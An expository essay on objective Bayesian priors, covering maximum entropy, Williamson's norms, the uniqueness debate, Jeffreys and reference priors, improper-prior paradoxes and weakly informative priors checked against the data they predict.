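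Jaynes had another rule for cases where someone knows a little about the quantity. *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) reports that Jaynes invented a problem about a die as a simple illustration. The problem is to assign a probability to each face, knowing only that the die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die.

Many distributions have an average of 4.5. Jaynes chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

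H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of face i. Entropy is zero when one face is certain and highest, at log 6 or 1.79, when all six are equally likely. MIT's lecture notes *Principle of Maximum Entropy* describe the goal as finding probabilities that match the known averages but are "otherwise as unbiased as possible".

To find the maximum, we add a term for each condition, one requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 and the other requiring an average of 4.5:

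−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + μ(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ i pᵢ − 4.5)

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + μ + λi = 0

so pᵢ is proportional to exp(λi). Dividing by the total gives

pᵢ = exp(λi) / Σⱼ exp(λj)

Solving numerically for an average of 4.5 gives λ of about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one before it.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
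| Probability with no known average | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Probability with an average of 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The entropy of this distribution is 1.61. A die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often, also averages 4.5, but its entropy is only 0.69. Anyone who chose that distribution would be claiming to know that the other four faces never come up.

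Counting sequences gives another reason for the rule. Twenty rolls that average 4.5 might contain ten 4s and ten 5s, which can occur in 184,756 different orders. They might instead contain one 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s, which is close to the maximum entropy distribution and can occur in about 168 billion orders. The argument is strong if all orders are equally likely, but that assumption is the principle of indifference again.

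### Objections to maximum entropy

The probabilities the rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we don't know a die's average roll, the rule gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6. If we list only "six" and "not six", it gives a six a probability of 1/2. The die's physical symmetry makes the six faces the natural choice. But a doctor considering possible causes of an illness has no similar symmetry to guide her, and she could count viral infection as one possibility or list every virus separately.

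The cube problem returns when maximum entropy is applied to continuous quantities. If we know only that a cube's side length, and therefore its volume, lies between 0 and 1, maximizing the integral version of entropy gives a uniform distribution for whichever of the two we apply it to, and these distributions conflict. Jaynes corrected the formula to −∫ p log(p/m), where m is a distribution representing complete ignorance. The result then no longer depends on whether we use length or volume, but with no other constraints it is just m. So m still needs a separate justification, and Jaynes relied on invariance for that.

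Maximum entropy can also conflict with Bayes' theorem, as Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971. Suppose an analyst knows nothing about a die today but will learn its long-run average tomorrow. Today, maximum entropy gives her a 1/3 probability that the next roll will be a 1 or a 6. Learning that the average is 4.5 or 2.5 would raise this to 0.40, and any other average except 3.5 would also raise it. But by the rules of probability, her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is possible here only if she is already certain that the die's average is 3.5.

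A bookmaker could take advantage of this. Today he gives her 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next roll is a 1 or a 6. If the average turns out to be, say, 4.5, he sells the ticket back to her tomorrow for 40 cents. She can never gain, and she loses unless the average is exactly 3.5. Defenders of Jaynes can reply that the long-run average isn't one of the outcomes of a single roll, so she had no probability for it. But she could assign probabilities to the possible averages, and then the conflict returns.

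### Williamson's version

The philosopher Jon Williamson accepts the conflict and gives up Bayes' theorem as the general rule for changing beliefs. His view has three norms, listed in the Mathematical Association of America's review of his book on objective Bayesianism. Under the probability norm, degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. Under the calibration norm, they must fit the evidence, including known frequencies. The equivocation norm covers whatever the evidence leaves open. According to the University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism*, it allows degrees of belief near 0 or 1 only where the other norms force them. For the die, calibration requires the average of 4.5, and equivocation then selects the probabilities in the table.

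When new evidence arrives, Williamson's agent applies the norms again to everything she knows. This gives the same result as Bayes' theorem if she learns only that some event has happened and the updated probabilities still fit her other evidence. Where the results differ, he prefers the norms. He thinks the bookmaker's argument is a poor test of an updating rule, because anyone whose beliefs will change in a foreseeable direction can be tricked in the same way, and such a change can be reasonable. This reply is coherent, but he still has to show that foreseeable changes are reasonable even though Bayes' theorem rules them out.

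His method can also give very different results from an ordinary Bayesian analysis. Suppose calibration requires the probability that the next patient responds to lie within a 95% confidence interval. After 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.65, and the agent adopts 0.5, the most equivocal value in it. After 300 successes in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.33, and she adopts 0.33. Unlike someone using Carnap's rule of equal sequences, she learns from experience, but she does so mostly through a frequentist interval.

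Williamson replies to the objection about dividing up possibilities by making probabilities relative to a language. He argues that a vocabulary that has served people well contains information about the world, so someone with a different vocabulary has different evidence. This preserves the link between evidence and belief, but it weakens the claim that evidence fixes one rational prior, since two engineers who have made identical observations could still disagree about the cubes if one thinks in lengths and the other in volumes.

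He also concedes that evidence doesn't always determine a single set of probabilities. On some infinite domains, no distribution is the most equivocal, so he lets the agent choose any that is equivocal enough. *Invariant Equivocation* describes objective Bayesianism as still a minority view and examines a disagreement between Williamson and another objective Bayesian, Masterton, over what "maximally equivocal" means.

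### Whether evidence permits more than one rational belief

Epistemologists debate the same issue in more general terms. According to the uniqueness thesis, a person's total evidence allows only one rational attitude toward any given claim. Permissivists think that some evidence allows more than one. The one rational attitude could be a range of probabilities rather than a single number. But a range that covered the answers from every description of the cube would be useless, because spreading probability evenly over the nth power of the side gives (1/2)ⁿ, which can be almost anything between 0 and 1 depending on n.

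In the best-known argument for uniqueness, the philosopher Roger White argued in 2005 that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a juror either to believe that the defendant is guilty or to believe that he is innocent. She could then skip the evidence and take a pill that gives her one of these beliefs at random, since either would be rational. But nobody should trust a belief from such a pill. White sees no reason to trust weighing the evidence more than taking the pill if weighing it could just as reasonably have led her to the opposite belief.

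Permissivists reply that people weigh evidence by different standards, and for a Bayesian those standards include the prior. Miriam Schoenfield argued in 2014 that a juror confident in her own standards will expect them to lead her to the truth more often than a pill would. This explains why she shouldn't take the pill, but not why she should prefer her standards to those of another juror who is just as confident in his.

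A common argument for permissivism, which goes back to William James, is that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and a bold person and a cautious one can reasonably balance these goals differently. The argument is more convincing for yes-or-no beliefs than for probabilities, because raising a probability from 0.6 to 0.7 isn't obviously bolder in the same sense.

The failures of indifference are a better argument against a unique rational prior. If uniqueness is true and the rational attitude is a single number, there is a correct probability that the cube's side is below 1/2 cm. Keynes, Carnap, Jaynes and Williamson found no general rule that identifies it. A defender of uniqueness can reply that this probability exists even though nobody knows how to find it. That may be true, but an analyst can't use a prior without knowing what it is.

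Permissivists have yet to explain how far permission extends, and *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* criticizes them for looking for counterexamples to uniqueness without doing so. They might allow one analyst to give a treatment a 30% chance of working and another to give it 40%, but most would want to exclude someone who is 99.9% sure that Harry is psychic. Goldstein faces the same difficulty in deciding which priors are reasonable. Shared data often bring people with different priors closer to agreement, which makes the exact boundary less important, but this doesn't help a juror or a doctor who has to decide on the evidence available now.

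## Reference priors: rules that derive a prior from the statistical model

Most statisticians who use objective priors want a rule that turns a statistical model into a prior, and they judge the rule largely by how well its answers perform. They don't claim that it gives the one rational prior for their evidence. The best-known rules are Jeffreys's rule and the reference prior, which José Bernardo proposed in 1979 and later refined with Berger.

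### Four meanings of "objective"

Berger lists four things that people mean by objective Bayesian analysis:

- A completely coherent objective method for learning from any data. Jeffreys and Jaynes hoped for this, but Berger thinks it is unattainable.
- The best way to combine and communicate uncertainty in one specific problem, such as estimating a correlation. Berger thinks statisticians can often achieve this, and should when they can.
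- A convention that a profession adopts where it needs objectivity. Berger thinks this is often the most anyone can hope for when testing hypotheses or choosing between models.
- A collection of ad hoc but useful methods. Few Bayesians who analyse a lot of data would disagree.

His later work relies more on convention. In *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun say that most attempts to formally define objectivity are misguided, because "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They look for priors that contain little information in some sense and lead to procedures that work well. Statisticians can then agree to use those priors for particular problems.

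Berger accepts that no data analysis is truly objective, since the choice of model usually affects the answer more than the prior does. He keeps the word "objective" mainly because science and regulation need the appearance of objectivity. Scientists go to statisticians for objective validation of their work. In a drug trial, the company selling the drug employs most of the scientists whose opinions could form a prior, so regulators prefer methods that leave those opinions out. One of his analyses, with about 3,000 unknowns, concerned government regulation of fuel efficiency. The car industry needed the analysis to look as objective as possible, and it used objective priors for the most politically contentious unknowns.

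Berger calls this argument both the heart and the superficiality of his position. It is a good reason to have a public rule, but the flat prior is also a public rule, so to justify a more complicated rule he has to show that it works better.

### The Jeffreys prior for a success rate

Jeffreys built his rule on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can be expected to locate an unknown quantity. It is the average curvature of the log likelihood at the true value. For x successes in n patients,

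log p(x | θ) = constant + x log θ + (n − x) log(1 − θ)

Differentiating twice and changing the sign gives

x/θ² + (n − x)/(1 − θ)²

The average value of x is nθ, so the Fisher information is

I(θ) = n/θ + n/(1 − θ) = n/(θ(1 − θ))

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of I(θ). Here n is a constant and drops out, leaving θ^(−1/2) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), which is the form of a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution.

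The square root makes the rule independent of scale. Suppose an analyst works with φ, some other one-to-one function of θ, such as θ². By the chain rule, I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², so

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

This is also the formula for converting a probability density from θ to φ, so the analyst gets the same prior whether she applies the rule to φ or applies it to θ and then converts. After 3 successes in 10 patients, flat priors on θ and θ² gave posterior means of 0.333 and 0.385. Jeffreys's rule gives a posterior mean of 0.318 whether it is applied to θ or to θ².

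This answers Fisher's objection about scales, but the prior still doesn't describe ignorance. The Jeffreys prior for a success rate, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives a 41% probability that the rate is below 10% or above 90%, about twice as much as the flat prior does, which many clinicians would find odd. With moderate data, the choice between the two hardly matters. After 5 successes in 30 patients, the posterior mean is 0.177 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.188 with the flat one, a small difference compared with the posterior standard deviation of about 0.07.

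The Jeffreys prior is also useful in regressions for yes-or-no outcomes. If a predictor perfectly separates the successes from the failures, maximum likelihood gives an infinite estimate, while the Jeffreys prior keeps it finite. *Progression to the mean* (2026) notes that SAS, Stata and R all offer this method as the Firth correction, named after the statistician who proposed it to reduce bias in small samples. A drawback is that the method pulls predicted probabilities towards 0.5.

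### Where Jeffreys's rule fails

For models with several unknowns, Jeffreys' rule uses the determinant of the Fisher information matrix and often gives poor results. Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, calls the rule great in one dimension and bad in higher dimensions.

One of his examples is a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Suppose a laboratory measures each of many specimens twice. Each specimen has its own true value, but the measurement error has the same variance for all of them. As the number of specimens grows, the posterior under Jeffreys's rule concentrates more and more tightly around half the true variance.

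In another example, there are 1,000 possible categories and three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half an observation to every category, or 500 in all. Category 240 has two thirds of the data, but its posterior mean is only 2.5/503, or about 0.005. Together, the two categories with data get less than 1% of the posterior probability.

Jeffreys abandoned his general rule when estimating the mean of a normal distribution with unknown variance. With ten measurements, the rule gives a 95% interval about 7% narrower than the standard one, because it doesn't subtract a degree of freedom for estimating the mean. He instead treated the mean and the variance separately, which restores the standard interval. Berger and colleagues know of no problem with several unknowns in which anyone has verified that the general rule is satisfactory.

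### Maximizing what the data can add

Bernardo's idea was to choose the prior that leaves the most for the data to teach. The information an analyst expects to gain from data x is

I(π) = ∫∫ p(x | θ) π(θ) log[π(θ | x)/π(θ)] dx dθ

The logarithm compares the posterior density with the prior density, and the integrals average this comparison over the parameter values and data the analyst expects. An analyst who is already certain of θ expects to gain no information from the data.

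Maximizing the expected information gain for the actual sample size gives strange priors. For a single patient, the maximizing prior puts probability 1/2 on a success rate of 0 and 1/2 on a success rate of 1, because one result then shows which rate is true. The expected gain is log 2, or 0.69, compared with 0.19 under the flat prior. But this prior rules out every rate in between, so nobody would want to analyse a trial with it.

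Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment k times and letting k grow without limit. The expected gain then measures all the information about θ that the analyst lacks. In a well-behaved model with one unknown, the posterior becomes approximately normal with variance 1/(k × I(θ)), and the expected gain is approximately

½ log(k/2πe) + ∫ π(θ) log[√I(θ)/π(θ)] dθ

where the π in 2πe is the number 3.14. The first term doesn't depend on the prior. The second is largest when the prior is proportional to √I(θ), so the reference prior for one unknown is usually the Jeffreys prior.

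The reference method also works where Fisher information doesn't exist. For example, if observations are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ, the reference prior is 1/θ. If the largest of ten observations is 100, the one-sided 95% interval for θ runs from 100 to 135, and such intervals contain the true maximum exactly 95% of the time.

With several unknowns, the analyst first names the parameter of interest. Bernardo and Berger then derive the prior in stages:

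1. Hold the parameter of interest fixed and find the reference prior for the other unknowns, called nuisance parameters.
2. Average the likelihood over that prior, which leaves a model with only the parameter of interest.
3. Find the reference prior for that parameter in the reduced model, and multiply the two priors together.

If the first-stage prior is improper, the calculation is done within finite bounds, which are then widened. Nuisance parameters are preferably handled one at a time where possible. This avoids the determinant that causes trouble in Jeffreys's rule, but the algebra can be difficult. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) approximates reference priors by computer instead.

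### Priors chosen for their coverage

Other rules are designed to give accurate coverage. The 95% credible intervals from a matching prior also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated data sets. Welch and Peers showed in 1963 that in regular models with one unknown, the Jeffreys prior achieves this more accurately than any other prior as the sample grows. With several unknowns, many priors may match for one parameter, but there may be no prior that matches for all of them. In some models, a group of transformations, such as changing the units and the zero point of a scale, leaves the form of the problem unchanged. Two natural priors follow from such a group, called left-Haar and right-Haar, and the right-Haar prior gives exact coverage. For the normal distribution, it is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. This rule doesn't always give a single prior, because a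 problem can have several suitable groups, as *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) points out.

Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, apply the idea to forecasts, so that events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time, which matters in insurance and climate risk. When they weight all probability levels equally, their rule gives the Jeffreys prior for one unknown parameter. For several unknown parameters, it often gives a prior that depends on the data. They acknowledge that the result may have no strict Bayesian interpretation.

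An example from Berger and colleagues shows that coverage isn't enough by itself. Two observations each equal θ + 1 or θ − 1, with equal probability. A rule estimates θ by their average if they differ, and by their shared value minus 1 if they agree. The rule is right 75% of the time overall, but its chance of being right is 100% when the observations differ and 50% when they agree. A flat prior gives exactly these two probabilities. Berger regards coverage as very desirable but not as a requirement, since in some problems it conflicts with a sensible answer for the data at hand.

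### The diagnosis example

The calculation Berger gave the psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, is his main evidence that objective priors perform well. Mossman wanted the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. If p₀ is the share of people with the disease, p₁ the chance of a positive test in someone who has it, and p₂ the chance in someone who doesn't, Bayes' theorem gives

θ = p₀p₁ / (p₀p₁ + (1 − p₀)p₂)

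Suppose 5 of 20 people have the disease, 15 of 20 with it test positive, and 5 of 20 without it test positive. Putting these proportions into the formula gives θ = 0.5. To find the uncertainty in θ, Berger gives each proportion a Jeffreys prior. The posteriors are then Beta(5.5, 15.5) for p₀, Beta(15.5, 5.5) for p₁ and Beta(5.5, 15.5) for p₂. Sorting 10,000 values of θ simulated from these posteriors gives a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.79.

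Mossman was not a Bayesian and wanted an interval with good coverage, so he and Berger simulated many data sets from known proportions, with samples of 20, and counted how often each method's interval missed the true θ. An ideal 95% interval misses 2.5% of the time on each side.

| True p₀, p₁, p₂ | Objective Bayes | Log odds | Gart-Nam | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 | 2.9% and 2.7% | 1.5% and 1.6% | 2.8% and 2.6% | 2.7% and 2.5% |
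| 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | 2.2% and 2.5% | 0.2% and 0.03% | 1.6% and 2.1% | 0.8% and 0.4% |
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.10 | 2.8% and 2.4% | 0.04% and 4.4% | 2.4% and 2.1% | 1.3% and 1.9% |

Each cell lists misses on the left first, then misses on the right. The other three methods are frequentist. In the last row, the log-odds interval misses only 4.4% of the time in total, but almost all the misses are on one side.

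The objective method stays close to 2.5% in all three cases, and its intervals were also shorter on average. Berger's claim that it clearly performs better than any of the others is a little too strong, because the delta method does slightly better in the first row and the Gart-Nam method is never far from 2.5%. Any psychiatrist with a spreadsheet can use the objective method, while a subjective analysis would need a new elicitation for every disease and test.

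The example is weaker evidence for the Jeffreys prior in particular. Berger never derived the reference prior for θ, and in his rejoinder he acknowledged that flat priors would probably have good coverage in this problem too.

### Too many rules

A rule for deriving priors can make analysts agree only if they choose the same rule. Berger remarks that inventing new criteria for the best objective prior has become a popular research pastime. *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026) derives a uniform, a Jeffreys and a reference prior for the same model.

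A new rule can even favor the parameter values that an older rule gives the least weight. In *Bayesimax Theory*, Vangala (2025) chooses the prior that leaves the analyst most uncertain, on average, after seeing the data. In large samples, this prior concentrates where the data are least informative. For a success rate, that is around 1/2, whereas the Jeffreys prior is lowest there and rises towards 0 and 1. Both rules can reasonably be said to assume as little as possible.

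Berger replies that the reference prior, once checked for invariance and coverage, is usually the clear winner for a given problem. His book with Bernardo and Sun, *Objective Bayesian Inference* (2024), recommends the reference approach. His reply is fair for estimation, where simulation can show which prior performs better if people agree on what counts as good performance. It is less convincing for choosing between models. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compared eight ways of assigning prior probabilities to regression models on eight desirable properties, and did not recommend any of them for general use.

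### Priors that change with the question or the design

For the same normal model and data, the reference prior changes if the quantity of interest is the mean divided by the standard deviation rather than the mean itself. A person's beliefs about the mean shouldn't depend on which quantity she plans to report.

In the example with 1,000 categories, the reference posterior for any one category has mean (x + 0.5)/(n + 1), where x is its count and n is the total. Category 240 gets 2.5/4, or 0.625, which is far more sensible than 0.005. However, each empty category gets 0.125 when it is the one of interest. Each mean may be reasonable alone, but the thousand means add up to about 126 instead of 1, so they can't be used together as the categories' probabilities.

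In *Overall Objective Priors* (2015), Berger, Bernardo and Sun therefore look for a single prior that works reasonably well for every quantity in a model. For the categories, they recommend adding 1/1,000 of an observation to each. The posterior means are then about 0.5 for category 240, 0.25 for category 876 and 1/4,000 for each of the others, which look sensible and add up to 1. An overall prior is somewhat less accurate for individual parameters, but its answers are consistent with each other.

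Objective priors can also depend on the experiment's design. Suppose the doctors in the ten-patient example had planned to stop at the third success, which came with the tenth patient. The likelihood is still proportional to θ³ × (1 − θ)⁷. But the number of patients is now random, with average 3/θ, and the Fisher information becomes 3/(θ²(1 − θ)). The Jeffreys prior is then proportional to θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−1/2), and the posterior mean is 3/10.5, or 0.286, instead of 0.318. This violates the likelihood principle, which holds that proportional likelihoods contain the same evidence about θ.

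Berger answers both objections by saying that objectivity only makes sense relative to a frame of reference, which includes the model and the question. He accepts that objectivity requires violating the likelihood principle, but says the violations are tiny in practice. In this example, the difference is about a quarter of a posterior standard deviation, and with 300 successes in 1,000 patients the estimates would differ by less than 0.001. So the design usually has little effect. The prior's dependence on the question is more serious, as the categories show.

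### Improper priors and losing bets

Many objective priors are improper, so the posterior might be too. Berger says that reference priors almost always give proper posteriors and that the Jeffreys prior usually does, while constant priors fairly often give improper ones. He admits that nobody understands well why the first two so rarely give improper posteriors.

Statisticians usually justify an improper prior by cutting it off at finite bounds, which makes it proper, and then widening the bounds. For any fixed data, the posteriors approach the one from the improper prior, as long as that posterior is proper. But this convergence isn't enough to rule out bad priors. *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié, 2026) discusses an example that Fraser, Monette and Ng published in 1985. In it, θ is an unknown positive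 whole number, and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or θ/2 rounded down (replaced by 1 when θ is 1).

Suppose x is 10. Then θ must be 5, 20 or 21, and a flat prior makes these equally probable, so the analyst gives a probability of 2/3 that θ is larger than x. She would give the same probability for every x. But whatever θ is, it is larger than x at most 1/3 of the time. If she keeps paying 66 cents for tickets that pay $1 when θ is larger than x, she will lose at least 32 cents per ticket on average. Statisticians call this strong inconsistency, and it can't happen with a proper prior.

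In *The formal definition of reference priors* (2009), Berger, Bernardo and Sun added a stricter condition. As the bounds widen, the difference between the two posteriors, averaged over the data the truncated prior predicts, must also shrink to zero. They call a prior permissible if some way of widening the bounds achieves this, and they require every reference prior to be permissible. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié proved in October 2026 that permissible priors can never be strongly inconsistent. This strengthens the case for reference priors, because until then only examples had suggested it.

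Their theorem doesn't cover priors that fail the condition. *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors* (Eaton and Freedman, 2004) constructs bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who sets odds using a frequently recommended prior for covariance matrices, which describe how several quantities vary together. Two years later, Berger wrote that statisticians had known for roughly 30 years that the Jeffreys prior for such matrices was bad, and that better ones were becoming available.

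A milder problem remains even for permissible priors. Suppose x is a single normal measurement of θ with standard deviation 1. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that θ is below x is always 1/2. But a gambler who bets at even odds that θ is below x, and bets only when x is positive, will win more than half of those bets whatever θ is. He wins 59% of them if θ is 1 but only 50.07% if θ is 3, and his advantage approaches zero as θ increases. This fits what Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call weak inconsistency, which they show can occur even with permissible priors.

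Berger uses the same measurement to argue that betting coherence is too strict a standard for communicating what data show, since almost any objective method would give 1/2. The argument is reasonable when the gambler's advantage is so slight, but it would be a poor defence of the whole-number example, where the analyst's probability is twice what it should be.

### The marginalization paradox

In 1973, Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described another contradiction that improper priors can cause. Suppose two Bayesians study the correlation ρ between two normally distributed measurements, such as height and weight. One has all the data and uses the right-Haar prior for the two means, the two standard deviations and ρ. Her posterior for ρ depends on the data only through r, the sample correlation. The other Bayesian sees only r, whose distribution depends only on ρ. He should be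 able to reach her posterior from some prior on ρ, but David Brillinger had shown in 1962 that no such prior exists.

Proper priors never cause this paradox. Despite the paradox, the posterior's intervals have exact coverage, even with only three pairs of measurements, as Berger and Sun (2008) proved in *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model*. Standard software was using approximations at the time. The reference prior for ρ avoids the paradox but loses exact coverage. Berger and Sun know of no way to choose between these two goals, so they present both priors.

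Some authors attribute the paradox to how people interpret improper priors. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, treats the posterior as a limit that is accurate with high probability over the data, and such limits need not obey Bayes' theorem in the form the paradox assumes. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) gives another example in which the paradox appears with a constant prior for a scale parameter φ but apparently vanishes with the more usual 1/φ. These replies explain the contradiction, but an analyst estimating a correlation still has to choose between exact coverage and agreement with the Bayesian who sees only r.

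### Is practical subjective analysis coherent?

Berger also argues that subjectivists can't fairly object. Since nobody can state a complete prior, they have to fill in the gaps, and different methods of doing so give different priors. If they use conjugate priors, the prior for θ changes with the experiment, just as a Jeffreys prior does. An expert who states percentiles for θ will almost certainly end up with a different prior than if she had predicted data. In a three-hour session on the correlation problem, she will give one prior for ρ if she has to cover all five unknowns and another if she discusses only ρ. Berger calls such cases practical marginalization paradoxes.

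He is right that nobody achieves perfect coherence, but an expert who notices that her two priors for ρ conflict can revise one of them. Kadane openly treats both the prior and the likelihood as approximations. An objective Bayesian whose rule gives conflicting priors can't revise them without changing the rule or using judgement. However, she can study the rule's errors in advance, as Berger and Mossman did, whereas an individual expert's errors are much harder to study that way.

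### What an objective posterior means

It is unclear what a posterior probability of 11% means if it isn't anyone's belief. Kass raised this problem in the 2006 exchange, in a list of nine questions for classifying Bayesians. He asked whether a default posterior can be anything other than an approximate subjective one, and called refusing to answer a cop-out. He also asked whether a default posterior could represent what any reasonable person ought to think, and whether "objective" means anything more than that the evidence is strong enough to force reasonable people to agree.

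Kass thinks Bayesian inference has a subjective foundation. He is happy to use default priors and chooses between them by their coverage, but he would be reluctant to report a posterior probability unless the data outweighed every relevant prior. He would rather call the approach "reference" or "pragmatic" Bayes than "objective".

Berger finds this too limiting. He thinks an objective posterior shows what someone starting with minimal information could learn from the data, and that it remains useful even when other reasonable priors would give different answers. In the problem with one normal measurement, he would be very comfortable with the objective answer, even though it is sensitive to the prior.

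The weakness in his answer is the phrase "minimal information", which the rules define differently, and he accepts that no definition is unambiguous. *Inferential Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism: reference priors often give excellent answers, but that doesn't make them objective knowledge about the unknown quantity. Berger has good evidence that his intervals are reliable in repeated use, which is a reason to trust the method. But that evidence doesn't establish how likely a given treatment is to work, considering everything else a doctor knows. After 3 successes in 10 patients, Kass would hesitate to report any posterior probability, while Berger would report the objective one and state the assumption behind it.

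## Convenience, default and weakly informative priors

Kass and Berger disagreed about what a posterior from a formal rule means, but many analysts never face that question because they use whatever prior makes the calculation easy or comes preset in their software. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, and his collaborators argue for a pragmatic approach. They treat the prior as an assumption like any other in the model and test it by looking at the data it predicts.

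### How vague priors became customary

Conjugate priors lost most of their computational advantage in the 1990s, when simulation methods made it possible to combine almost any prior with almost any likelihood. The program BUGS brought these methods to many applied researchers. *Prior distributions*, a chapter of the book on BUGS, explains that the program requires proper priors, with one exception. Users who wanted a flat prior therefore got into the habit of choosing proper priors with very large variances. The chapter describes many of these as "only just proper" and warns that they can still have unintended influence.

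A very wide prior is often harmless. *What is a prior distribution?* (2012), a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of someone stepping on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. The prior for their weight is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. It puts half its probability on negative weights and 92% on values more than 1,000 kg from zero. Nobody believes this, but the scale is so precise that the posterior is centered on the reading, with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg.

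Software presets have since made the choice even easier. In 2025, four popular programs had very different ones:

- rstanarm, which fits regressions using the simulation program Stan, gave each coefficient a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 2.5, rescaled to suit the spread of the data.
- brms, which also uses Stan, gave regression coefficients a flat, improper prior.
- JASP, a point-and-click program, used a Cauchy prior with scale 0.707 for the standardised difference between two groups. Half of its probability lies between −0.707 and 0.707.
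- Mplus, which many psychologists use, gave the regression coefficients of continuous outcomes a normal prior with a practically infinite variance.

An analyst who accepts the presets can therefore change the prior just by switching programs. *The Prior* (2017) contrasts this reliance on presets with a project that built a predictive index from expert judgement. The team had no data and expected none soon, so they relied entirely on the prior and tested it intensively before accepting it.

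### Judging a prior by the data it predicts

A linear regression assumes a straight-line relationship between two quantities. The analyst doesn't have to believe the relationship is perfectly straight, but does check whether the assumption is good enough. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, treat priors the same way. They doubt that it matters whether a prior is subjective or objective, and ask instead, "Could this prior generate the type of data we expect to see?"

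A prior predictive check uses simulation to test whether a prior is reasonable. The analyst draws values of the unknown quantities from the prior, simulates data from the model for each draw, and checks whether the data look plausible to someone who knows the subject.

Suppose an analyst models the treatment's success rate on the log-odds scale, log(θ/(1 − θ)), as regressions for yes-or-no outcomes do. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a rate of 99% has log-odds of about 4.6. A normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10 puts much of its probability on extreme success rates, even though it looks vague. A value only one standard deviation above the mean corresponds to a success rate of 99.995%.

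| Standard deviation of the prior | Probability of a success rate below 1% or above 99% | Probability that all ten patients have the same outcome | Mean after 3 of 10 | Mean after 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 78% | 0.301 | 0.010 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 14% | 0.334 | 0.107 |

Few doctors would expect all ten patients to have the same outcome 78% of the time, so the wide prior fails the check. The narrower prior is weakly informative because it makes extreme success rates improbable but keeps rates from 10% to 90% plausible.

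The choice of prior hardly matters after 3 successes in 10 patients, but after no successes, the narrower prior gives an estimate ten times as high. Gelman and his co-authors make the same point with 75 trials. Almost any prior will do if 40 are successes, but an analyst has to choose the prior very carefully if all 75 are. So a prior that worked well in one study can fail in the next.

The check also catches priors that analysts carry over from another model. Bürkner and Vehtari (2025) give an example in *Prior specification for regression models*, part of their code for the book *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026). They reanalyse the reaction times of 18 people who slept less than three hours a night for a week. Their prior for the average reaction time is normal, with mean 250 milliseconds and standard deviation 100. They then model the logarithm of the reaction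 time and deliberately reuse the same numbers. The prior now implies a typical reaction time of e²⁵⁰ milliseconds, a number with 109 digits. Their replacement, a normal prior on the log scale with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.55, puts a typical reaction time between about 50 and 440 milliseconds.

### Why a prior depends on the likelihood

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt's main example is a 2007 paper reporting that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points.

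About 48.5% of births are girls, and this share is very stable. It differs by about half a percentage point between black and white Americans, and other known factors make similar or smaller differences. There is little reason to expect parents' looks to matter more. The table compares a flat prior for the difference linked to parents' looks with two normal priors centred on zero.

| Prior for the difference | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that beautiful parents have more girls |
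|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 3.3 points | 99% |
| Weakly informative, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 64% |
| Informative, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 0.1 points | 53% |

The survey of three thousand people is far too small to measure a difference of a fraction of a point. If the true difference could plausibly be 5 points or more, the same sample would be large enough for a flat prior to work well. Whether a prior is vague or influential therefore depends on how much information the data contain about the quantity being estimated.

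This is puzzling because a prior is supposed to describe what people knew about a quantity before the study, regardless of how the study measures it. The three authors point out that almost every method of choosing a prior, short of fully stating one's beliefs, already makes the prior depend on the measurement, and that the reference prior does so explicitly. They resolve this by treating all priors as approximations. The likelihood determines which parts of a prior will affect the answer, so those parts need care.

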